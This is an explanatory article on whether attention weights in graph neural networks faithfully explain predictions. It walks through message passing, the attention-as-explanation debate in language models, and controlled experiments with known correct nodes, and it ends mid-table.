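# Attention weights in graph neural networks as explanations, and how network depth affects them

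## Graph neural networks, attention and explanations: the basics

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph here is a set of nodes and a set of edges joining pairs of them, usually with a list of numbers for each node, called its features. Each layer of the network updates every node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours, and the network computes a prediction from the result. Molecules, citation networks, roads and power grids can all be represented as graphs. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default kind of model for data with relational structure.

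Some GNNs also compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each node or edge counts in the calculation. Because the weights are attached to recognisable things, such as atoms, people tend to read them as reasons for the prediction. *A multitask GNN-based interpretable model for discovery of selective JAK inhibitors*, a paper on drugs that block the Janus kinase family of enzymes, colours the atoms of a candidate molecule by weights calculated with an attention formula. Darker colours indicate more impact, and the paper treats the high-scoring atoms as crucial for selectivity. *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry*, a review, accepts attention patterns only as diagnostic signals, not as direct proof of mechanism.

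### From atoms to a prediction

Ethanol, for example, is two carbons and an oxygen in a row, C–C–O, if its hydrogens are left out. In its graph, each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. A simple choice of features gives each carbon the vector [1, 0] and the oxygen [0, 1]. Real models add more features, such as the type of each bond.

Graph neural networks usually label either a whole graph or single nodes. Labeling a whole graph could mean predicting whether a molecule binds to a certain protein, or how soluble it is. In Cora, a standard test set for labeling nodes, the nodes are 2,708 documents and the edges are citations. The features record which words a document contains, and the network has to sort each document into one of seven classes.

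Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models follow one scheme, which they named message passing. Write $h_v^t$ for the features of node $v$ after $t$ rounds (so $h_v^0$ is the raw input), $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ for the features of the edge between $v$ and a neighbour $u$. One round is

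$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_u^t, h_v^t, e_{uv})\Big).$$

The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour's features. The network sums these messages into a single vector, and the function $U_t$ combines that vector with the node's previous features. Training sets the parameters of both functions. All nodes share these parameters, so a single trained network can run on graphs of any size.

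With the simplest possible choice, where the message is just the neighbour's vector and the update is plain addition, ethanol goes like this:

| Atom | Input | After 1 layer | After 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | [1, 0] | [2, 0] | [4, 1] |
| Middle carbon | [1, 0] | [2, 1] | [5, 2] |
| Oxygen | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | [3, 2] |

After one layer, the second number in the first carbon's vector is still 0 because nothing from the oxygen has reached it. After two layers that number is 1, because information from the oxygen has passed through the middle carbon. A node's receptive field at a given layer is the set of input nodes that can affect its features at that layer. It starts as the node alone and grows by one hop per layer. After $l$ layers, a node's vector covers the structure and content of its $l$-hop neighbourhood (*The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, 2023).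 A two-layer network therefore cannot carry information to a node from an atom three bonds away.

To label a node, the network applies a classifier to that node's final vector. To label a graph it first has to get from many vectors to one, and this last step is the readout:

$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^T \mid v \in G\}),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The function $R$ must give the same result whatever order the nodes come in, and the common choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. They do not keep the same information. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) showed that a sum can preserve the full collection of node features, while a mean preserves only proportions and a maximum ignores how often a feature occurs. On ethanol's raw features the sum is [2, 1], the mean is [2/3, 1/3] and the maximum is [1, 1]. A molecule with four carbons and two oxygens would have a different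 sum but the same mean and the same maximum.

Pooling is any step that reduces a graph to fewer nodes or, in the extreme case of readout, to a single vector. Some pooling methods merge clusters of nodes. Top-k pooling instead scores each node, keeps the highest-scoring ones and drops the rest.

### Attention as learned weights

In plain message passing with a sum, every message counts at full strength. Attention multiplies each term by a weight, and the network computes these weights from the features, afresh for every input. It first produces a raw score $e_i$ for each of the $n$ competing items. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

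$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight depends on how its score compares with the other scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If 200 nodes share the total weight instead of 20, the average weight drops from 0.05 to 0.005, even though no node has become less relevant.

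Node attention puts one weight on each node. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

$$Z_i = \alpha_i X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$ and the weights add up to 1 over the whole graph. Its use is in pooling: it settles which nodes count in the result, or which nodes survive at all. In their version the network keeps a node only if its weight exceeds a threshold. That is not the same as giving the node a tiny weight, they point out. A node with features near zero remains in the graph, the next layer adds a constant (the bias) to its features, and this affects its neighbours.

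Edge attention puts a weight on each message. The best-known form comes from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, where a node's new features are a weighted sum over its neighbours:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big).$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself. A small learned function computes a score from the features of nodes $i$ and $j$, and a softmax over the neighbourhood of $i$ turns that score into $\alpha_{ij}$. Because the softmax runs over a different neighbourhood for each node, the weight from $j$ to $i$ generally differs from the weight from $i$ to $j$. The weights let a node take more from some neighbours than from others during message passing. Each layer computes its own weights, so an edge in a three-layer network has at least three in each direction.

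Veličković and colleagues suggested only that analysing attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation. Later writers have been less careful. For example, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) describes attention weights as direct indicators of relevance.

### What an explanation of a prediction is

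An explanation of a single prediction scores each node or edge of the input graph by how much it mattered to the model's output. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues call this an attribution in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, and note that users often see it as a heatmap over the original data. Keeping only the nodes or edges that score above a cut-off gives a subgraph, such as a particular set of atoms and bonds in a molecule.

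Attention weights are one source of such scores, and a cheap one, since the network computes them anyway. The main alternative is a post-hoc explainer, a separate procedure that someone runs on the model after training. A very simple one, which Knyazev and colleagues used, deletes one node at a time and records how far the output moves:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_{j} |y_j - y|},$$

where $y$ is the prediction for the full graph and $y_i$ the prediction without node $i$. For a graph of $N$ nodes this takes $N + 1$ runs of the model. Other explainers use gradients, that is, how fast the output changes as an input number changes. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradient of the model's output $F$ along the way:

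$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + u(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, du.$$

The scores $a_i$ add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the blank one.

### A right answer from the wrong atoms

One way to test an explanation is to build a task in which the relevant nodes are known in advance and check whether the explanation finds them. Explanation accuracy is how well it does so. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

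McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, did this with molecules. They wrote 16 artificial rules for what counts as "binding", labelled real molecules by each rule, trained GNNs on the labels, and scored every atom with Integrated Gradients. In one molecule, where the rule required a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons), the ring atoms scored between 0.07 and 0.29, and the highest-scoring atom outside the ring scored 0.03. The AUC is 1 because it depends only on the order of the scores, so the small gap between 0.07 and 0.03 doesn't lower it.

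The networks were nearly perfect at sorting the molecules. Their AUC on that task was at least 0.94 for every rule, and mostly 0.99 or more. The AUC for finding the right atoms was another matter:

| Rule for "binds" | Atom AUC, graph convolution network | Atom AUC, message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.89 | 0.77 |
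| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Either the explainer was highlighting the wrong atoms, or the networks had learned something other than the rule. The clearest case is another rule, for molecules that bind the receptor protein ADRB2, which required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a positively charged amine group, NH2+. The network's AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but the explanation's AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance. (A molecule gets about 0.11 when one of the rule's nine atoms ranks first and the other eight rank last.) The scores consistently highlighted only the NH2+, so McCloskey and colleagues slightly changed a binding molecule to break the rule. The network's score fell from 0.999 to 0.995, and it still classed the molecule as a binder.

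The explanation was right about the model, which had learned a shortcut instead of the rule, and the shortcut happened to give the right answers in the original data. Explanation accuracy therefore has to be distinguished from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model in fact used. Here explanation accuracy was very low, but faithfulness was good, as far as the altered molecule can show. An explainer that highlighted the whole rule would have scored close to 1 on explanation accuracy while misleading readers about how the model worked.

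Ordinary test sets tend to miss such shortcuts. *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), a later version of the work, added or removed up to two atoms or bonds in each held-out molecule. The resulting test set was about 5,000 times larger, and the networks' AUC fell for almost every rule. Two equally accurate models may also rely on different atoms. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* compared graph attention networks that predicted the activity of compounds about equally well, and found different and often opposing explanations.

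Explanation accuracy can also be low when nothing is wrong with the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that has to tell graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. It can learn to answer "A" by default and switch only when it detects B. The network then never uses motif A, even though motif A is the known correct explanation for half the graphs. Half a motif may also be enough for the right answer, and a faithful explanation will then leave out the other half.

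### Sufficiency and necessity

Outside artificial tasks there is seldom a list of correct nodes to compare with. What remains is to change the graph and watch the prediction. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, separates explanations that are sufficient from explanations that are necessary. Let $S$ be the highlighted part of graph $G$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. The two tests are

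$$\text{sufficiency: } p(G) - p(S) \text{ near } 0, \qquad \text{necessity: } p(G) - p(G \setminus S) \text{ large},$$

where $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the highlighted part. The highlighted part is sufficient if it alone keeps the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. (The literature also calls these tests "fidelity+" and "fidelity−", but papers disagree about which is which.)

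A substructure can easily be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a model has correctly learned the rule "contains a phenyl", and a molecule has two phenyls. Either phenyl is sufficient, but neither is necessary. Under the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the amine is necessary but not sufficient.

Both tests have weaknesses. The whole input is always sufficient, but an explanation that highlights everything is no help, so *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, includes size as a criterion. The second problem is harder to fix. Removing an atom from a molecule may leave a structure that breaks the rules of chemical bonding and is unlike anything in the model's training data. The prediction may then change because the graph is strange, not because the atom mattered. Proszewska and Siddharth reviewed earlier papers on GNN explanation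 and found that 14 of the 16 that test sufficiency don't account for this. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) runs both tests with explanations of equal size and uses the scores only to compare methods, which seems to be about all the scores can support.

Researchers can apply all of these tests to attention weights once they have decided which part of the input each weight represents. This looks easy for a weight on raw atoms, but researchers disagree about weights on features from later layers. Knyazev and colleagues hold that such a weight represents the importance of an entire neighbourhood. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, a paper on screening possible drugs by computer, holds that a node's final features still belong directly to the atom it started from. Does a large weight mean that the input node or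 edge it is assigned to drove the prediction, and does the answer depend on the layer?

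## What must be true for an attention weight to be an explanation

Getting from "this node has a large weight" to "this node drove the prediction" takes five premises:

1. The weight governs how much of the signal passes.
2. The thing weighted corresponds to an identifiable part of the input.
3. The signal has no other route to the output.
4. Later layers neither cancel the weight nor read information off the weight itself.
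5. Equally good models would give similar weights.

People who colour atoms by attention seldom state any of these, and each can fail while the others hold.

### A small example for each premise

Attention multiplies a vector by a weight, so the size of what is passed on (premise 1) depends on both. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as much, so a heatmap of the weights would rank the two in the wrong order. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this mismatch in the language model BERT. Some of BERT's largest weights fall on a marker that separates two passages of text and has no content. The vectors those weights multiply tend to be short (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69), so the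 marker contributes little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero.

A vector's length is also only a rough guide to its effect on the output. If the output is a linear function with coefficients $w$, node $i$ adds $\alpha_i (w \cdot x_i)$ to it. This term is zero when $x_i$ is perpendicular to $w$, however long $x_i$ is, and negative when $x_i$ points away from $w$.

Premise 2, that the weighted thing corresponds to an identifiable part of the input, already fails for ethanol. With the simple additive message passing of the earlier example, the first carbon's vector after two layers is

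$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the raw features of the first carbon, the middle carbon and the oxygen. A weight of 0.9 on this vector looks like a weight on the first carbon, but the middle carbon makes up just as much of it. A weight on the raw atoms doesn't have this problem.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, violates premise 3, that the signal has no other route. If attention scales a node's features $x$ by $\alpha$ and a skip connection then adds $x$ back, the result is $(1 + \alpha)x$. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore pass on $1.99x$ and $1.01x$, so a 99-fold difference in the weights produces less than a twofold difference in the signal. Even a node with a weight of zero passes on $x$ unchanged.

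Later layers can cancel a weight (premise 4) by multiplying it by a small number. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer graph attention network in which one edge had a weight of 0.9 in the first layer. The second layer scaled the result by 0.25, which left 0.225.

The other half of premise 4 concerns whether the weights themselves encode the label. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) imagine a text classifier whose attention highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then get the label from the position of the large weight, whatever the words mean. To test whether trained models do something similar, they added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review in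 a dataset and restricted attention to these tokens and the review's first five words. The weights did encode the label in the version with the simplest later layers, where "A" received 68% of the weight in positive reviews and "B", "C" and "D" together received 93% in negative ones.

Ethanol's raw features also show how premise 5 can fail. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on the two carbons and 0.2 on the oxygen give the weighted sum [0.8, 0.2]. Swapping the carbons' weights leaves the sum and the prediction unchanged, but the heatmap now highlights the other carbon. Whether this should count against attention is disputed. If the two sets of weights came from different training runs, each heatmap might be a fair account of its own model. Still, a chemist who wants to know which atom matters for solubility would not want the answer to depend on the training run.

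### The dispute in language processing

Researchers first debated these premises for models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained attention models on ten English datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and reading-comprehension questions. Their main model uses a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) that processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. The attention layer assigns a weight to each hidden state, and a classifier takes the weighted sum as input. They also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately, so each word's vector contains no information about the other words.

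They then compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output after deleting the word. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For the two-class tasks, the figures are for one class.

| Dataset | Attention vs. gradient, recurrent model | Attention vs. gradient, word-by-word model | Attention vs. deletion, recurrent model |
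|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (positive) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey) | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Anemia, hospital records (chronic) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions with two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Comparing the two models bears on premise 2. They differ in whether the words are mixed before attention weights them, and the model that mixes them does much worse. Jain and Wallace also suspected mixing was the cause, because the recurrent model computes its weights on hidden states that may depend on every word, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

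Some of the agreement in the word-by-word model comes from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, and in such a simple model a word's gradient then contains its weight as a factor. But the word-by-word model's weights also agreed better with the deletion scores, by about 0.375 on average.

In their other experiment, they changed the weights but not the hidden states. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Often the output hardly moved, even where a single word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for the question-answering tasks). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no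 overlap. For many texts, the search ended near the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 with both.

Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in their records are probably enough to identify the disease, and reducing the attention weight on those words did change the prediction.

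Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights give the same output, neither set can be called the reason for it. This argument relies on premise 5. Their result may also be another effect of mixing, since shuffling the weights can't change the output much if every hidden state contains roughly the same summary of the text.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention function would produce them. The ethanol example above has the same weakness, because an attention function that uses only an atom's own features must give two identical carbons the same weight, not 0.6 and 0.2. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation has to be the only one, so on their view attention can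 be an explanation even if premise 5 is false.

They proposed four tests and began with six of the two-class datasets. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The last three columns come from a separate, simpler model that handles each word on its own and takes its attention weights from outside.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, original model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
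|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The comparison with uniform weights tests whether learned attention weights improve the model's performance, which is close to premise 1. On the two news datasets, they barely do. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets from their later tests. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of these datasets, 20 Newsgroups, so some of the strongest evidence against attention as explanation comes from a task in which attention made little difference.

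Next they trained the same model from eight random seeds, which tests premise 5 directly. On SST the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a great deal between seeds, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search could change them. Other text models seem less stable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* reports that the 2019 study's most important units differed by 40–60% on average between seeds.

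Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to match the first model's predictions with weights as different as possible. This meets their own objection, because a real attention function now produces the alternative weights. On IMDb the adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, level with the original, at a divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69 or so. Premise 5 is therefore false for at least some models and tasks. It may hold better for others, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the method to question answering and to inference between sentences, and could not produce different weights there.

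The adversary's weights did badly in the simple model, except on Anemia, while the original model's weights helped it on all four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary training puts weight on useful words. It probably does, but a word can be useful for the task without the model relying on it. The adversary classified film reviews as well as the original model did, even though its weights did badly in the simple model. Its predictions must have depended on more than the highlighted words. The extra information probably came from the hidden states, each of which can contain much of the review.

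The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful. They added that their adversarial models should worry anyone who expects attention to give the only faithful explanation.

### What graphs add

The arithmetic of premise 1 carries over directly, but the length of a node's vector can now depend on how many neighbours the node has. After two layers of the additive example, the vectors for ethanol's first carbon, middle carbon and oxygen have lengths of about 4.1, 5.4 and 3.6. Even with equal weights, the middle carbon would contribute the most, because it sits between the other two atoms and so has the longest vector.

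Other routes to the output (premise 3) are easy to find in recent graph models. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, multiply each message by

$$w_{ij} = (1-\gamma)\tilde{A}_{ij} + \gamma\alpha_{ij},$$

where $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is a fixed number that depends on how many neighbours the two nodes have, and $\gamma$ is a learned number that training pulls towards 0.8. At exactly 0.8, an edge with zero attention still carries a fifth of its fixed weight. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, work with a more drastic case. In their system a GNN compresses part of a knowledge graph into a vector for a language model, but the language model also receives the same part of the graph written out as text. A fact to which the GNN gives no weight at all can still decide the answer.

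The weights of graph models can also carry hidden information. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) describe graphs that each contain one green and one violet node, and whose class depends on whether they have more red or blue nodes. A model can classify these graphs perfectly while highlighting only the green node for one class and only the violet node for the other. A second perfect model can swap the two colours and give the opposite explanations, so premise 5 fails as well. It also fails without such a construction. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that GNNs built to explain themselves gave inconsistent explanations when trained from different seeds. They attributed this to weak limits on the size of the explanation, which let in edges the prediction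 doesn't need.

Graph networks differ from recurrent text models mainly in premise 2. A recurrent model can mix the whole text into every hidden state in a single pass, so Jain and Wallace essentially had a mixed model and an unmixed one to compare. Message passing mixes information one hop at a time, so the premise holds for weights on raw nodes and weakens as the receptive field grows. How fast it weakens depends on the graph. In ethanol, for example, the middle carbon's receptive field covers the whole molecule after one layer. A designer can choose how much mixing happens before attention is applied.

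Magister and Liò point out that node vectors stay hard to interpret even with attention on each node's incoming messages, although the weights show which neighbours count for more. An edge's score can also depend on the rest of the graph. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran self-explaining GNNs a second time, on the subgraphs the models had highlighted. Some edges, mostly ones irrelevant to the task, received different scores. The models calculate these scores from node vectors after message passing, so weakening some edges changes the scores of others.

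### GNN researchers still disagree

Shin and colleagues observed that work on explaining GNNs had never had the thorough debate seen in language processing. Researchers mostly averaged the weights over layers and used the result as a baseline. They have since become somewhat firmer in their positions but have not moved closer to agreement.

Kor Sade and colleagues doubt that attention weights are reliable as faithful attributions, and they describe this view as the consensus. They replace the GNN in their system with one whose output is an exact sum of contributions from single nodes. Part of their argument comes from Jain and Wallace's work on text models. The part specific to graphs is premise 2: repeated message passing entangles each node's contribution with those of its neighbours.

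Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, accept attention weights as an explanation because they passed a test. Their model locates a robot using a graph of places and objects in a simulated office. They removed each of six object classes in turn, such as couches or plants, and found that attention correlated with the resulting changes in performance. However, their attention layer comes after two layers of message passing, so the weight on a couch also covers information from nodes within two hops of it. Testing whole classes also can't show whether the weight on a particular couch is right.

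Other results also support treating attention weights as explanations under certain conditions. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) found attention the most faithful of three methods, but only in models trained to concentrate their attention on a few neighbours. In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026), removing the neighbour with the largest learned weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one, though the effect was weaker on another dataset. Shin and colleagues call attention-based GNNs "highly explainable", provided one first corrects the weights for the effects of later layers. Magister and Liò consider the question open and use attention cautiously in their own design.

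These researchers disagree partly because they test different things. The objection about entangled neighbourhoods applies to any weight computed after message passing, however well it does in experiments. A removal test instead checks directly whether the weights identify the nodes that matter to the prediction. A model can pass even if each weight refers to a mixture of neighbouring nodes, for example when relevant nodes tend to be adjacent. Passing is good evidence about that model on that kind of graph, but it gives little reason to trust the weights of a deeper network or of one trained on graphs where the relevant nodes are scattered.

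## Node attention in controlled experiments

A removal test can show which nodes a trained network relies on, but not which nodes should have received high attention. Testing that requires knowing the correct nodes beforehand. Knyazev and colleagues built three tasks in which the correct nodes are known, two artificial and one made from images of handwritten digits. They compared networks with no attention, ordinary attention, and attention trained on the correct nodes.

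### Dropping nodes by weight

Their attention layer is a variant of top-k pooling. Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, score each node by projecting its features $x_i$ onto a learned vector $p$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i \cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

After dropping all but the top $k$ nodes, the layer maps each remaining node's score to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the node's features by the result. This multiplication makes it possible to train $p$ by gradient descent, because every change in $p$ then affects the output. With selection alone, a tiny change in $p$ would usually leave the same nodes selected and the output unchanged, so there would be no gradient to follow.

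Knyazev and colleagues noticed that these scaled survivors have the same form as attention. They merged the two ideas, computed the weights with a softmax, and replaced the fixed $k$ with a threshold $\tilde{\alpha}$:

$$Z_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i X_i & \text{if } \alpha_i > \tilde{\alpha} \\ \text{absent} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold matters when graphs differ in size. Suppose four nodes are relevant in each of two graphs, one with 20 nodes and the other with 200. Top-k pooling normally keeps a fixed share of the nodes. A share of 20% keeps the right four nodes in the small graph, but it also keeps 36 irrelevant nodes in the large one. A threshold can keep just the four relevant nodes in both graphs.

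"Absent" nodes are deleted from the graph. If the 196 irrelevant nodes of the large graph were kept with zeroed features, the bias that the next layer adds to each of them could easily outweigh the contribution of the four relevant nodes. But deleting nodes may leave some of the remaining ones without neighbours. Gao and Ji reduce this risk by linking nodes up to two hops apart before they delete any. Knyazev and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because nearby nodes tended to get similar weights, so they kept or deleted whole neighbourhoods together.

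A layer like this is attractive for explanation because it can be applied directly to the input. Knyazev and colleagues argue that the network's output then depends only on the nodes that remain, which would satisfy premise 3 (the signal has no other route). This is nearly true, but the softmax runs over all the nodes before the threshold removes any, so the dropped nodes still affect the weights of the remaining ones. The effect is negligible if the remaining nodes hold 99% of the total weight, but if they hold only half, the dropped nodes have halved their features.

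### Three tasks with known answers

In COLORS, each node of a random graph is red, green or blue, with features [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1], and the network has to count the green nodes. The true attention weight is $1/N_{green}$ for a green node and 0 for any other. The edges don't affect the answer, although message passing still mixes colours across them. Training uses 500 graphs of 4 to 25 nodes. The first test set has graphs of the same size, the second has graphs of up to 200 nodes, and the third adds new colours to the large graphs. The new colours contain no green, so the true weights stay the same.

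In TRIANGLES, the network counts triangles, which are sets of three nodes all joined to each other. If node $i$ belongs to $T_i$ triangles, its true weight is $T_i / \sum_j T_j$. The task was hard for GNNs, so Knyazev and colleagues gave each node its number of neighbours as a feature. They trained on 30,000 graphs of up to 25 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 100.

MNIST-75SP turns images of handwritten digits into graphs with at most 75 nodes. Each node is a superpixel, a small patch of similar pixels. A node's features are its brightness and position, and edges depend on the distance between patches. Every patch with nonzero brightness has the same true weight, and the black background has none. Two further test sets add random noise to the brightness, one of them in colour.

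Comparison with the true weights in the two counting tasks suits node removal particularly well, which affects how to read the results. If a network counts perfectly, removing one of four green nodes changes its answer by one, and removing any other node doesn't change it. The normalised removal scores are therefore 1/4 and 0, exactly the true weights. The same is true for triangles, since removing node $i$ destroys $T_i$ of them.

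The true weights also contain the answer. A weight of 1/4 on a green node means there are four green nodes. In a graph with $T$ triangles, a node in just one of them has weight $1/(3T)$. A later layer could get the count from the size of a weight alone, which is the danger described under premise 4. This makes the best results below somewhat less impressive.

On MNIST-75SP, the true weights are only a reasonable guess, because a network could recognise a digit from the shape of the black background, just as a person can recognise a white 7 on black paper from the shape of the black area.

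### Right answers with the wrong weights

Knyazev and colleagues tested several networks, all with two or three layers. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, sums the features of neighboring nodes. ChebyNet can combine features from several hop distances in a single layer, and ChebyGIN combines the two designs.

"Unsupervised" attention is attention as people normally train it, with no signal except the error on the task. Supervised attention adds a penalty for departing from the true weights:

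$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \alpha_i^{true} \log\frac{\alpha_i^{true}}{\alpha_i},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Networks without attention have no weights to check, so their AUC comes from removing one node at a time, with the formula given earlier. The figures for COLORS are below. Accuracies are in per cent, with standard deviations over 100 training runs where these are large, and the AUC covers all the test graphs together. These are results for small networks from 2019, so the comparisons between rows matter more than the levels.

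| Network and attention | Original size | Larger | Larger, new colours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, no attention | 96 ± 10 | 71 ± 22 | 26 ± 11 | 0.992 (by removal) |
| GIN, unsupervised, top-k | 99.6 | 17 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| GIN, unsupervised, threshold | 94 ± 18 | 13 ± 7 | 11 ± 6 | 0.72 ± 0.15 |
| GIN, supervised, top-k | 87 | 39 ± 18 | 28 ± 8 | 0.999 |
| GIN, supervised, threshold | 100 | 96 ± 9 | 89 ± 18 | 0.998 |
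| ChebyNet, no attention | 100 | 93 ± 12 | 15 ± 7 | 0.998 (by removal) |
| ChebyNet, unsupervised, threshold | 80 ± 30 | 16 ± 10 | 11 ± 6 | 0.67 ± 0.31 |
| ChebyNet, supervised, threshold | 100 | 94 ± 8 | 75 ± 17 | 0.998 |

The third row matters most for explanation. GIN with unsupervised attention counted the green nodes correctly in 94% of the original-size graphs, which it could hardly have done without responding to green nodes. Yet its weights ranked a green node above a non-green one only 72% of the time, so someone who coloured the nodes by attention would often have highlighted red or blue ones.

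The threshold may explain how both can be true. It was typically about 0.03 for unsupervised attention on COLORS. In a graph of 25 nodes, equal weights would be 0.04 each, so every node would be kept, and later layers could count the green ones whatever the weights were. In a graph of 200 nodes, equal weights would be 0.005 each, and the same threshold would remove every node. This is probably part of why accuracy falls to 13% on larger graphs, where the same network without attention reaches 71%.

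Scoring the nodes by the effect of removing them gave an AUC of 0.992. These scores come from a GIN without attention, so this figure and the one for attention describe different networks. The removal result still shows that a GIN can learn to rely on the green nodes, and that a simple procedure applied after training can detect this reliance. Attention trained with the network on the same task usually fails to reveal it.

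The gap is much smaller on the other tasks. The table shows results for the strongest network on each task, which is ChebyGIN on TRIANGLES and ChebyNet on the digits. Networks with attention use threshold pooling. In the last row, the network received the true attention weights directly. The method in the weak supervision row is explained below.

| Attention | Triangles, original size | Triangles, larger | Triangles, AUC | Digits, clean | Digits, noisy | Digits, colour noise | Digits, AUC |
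|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
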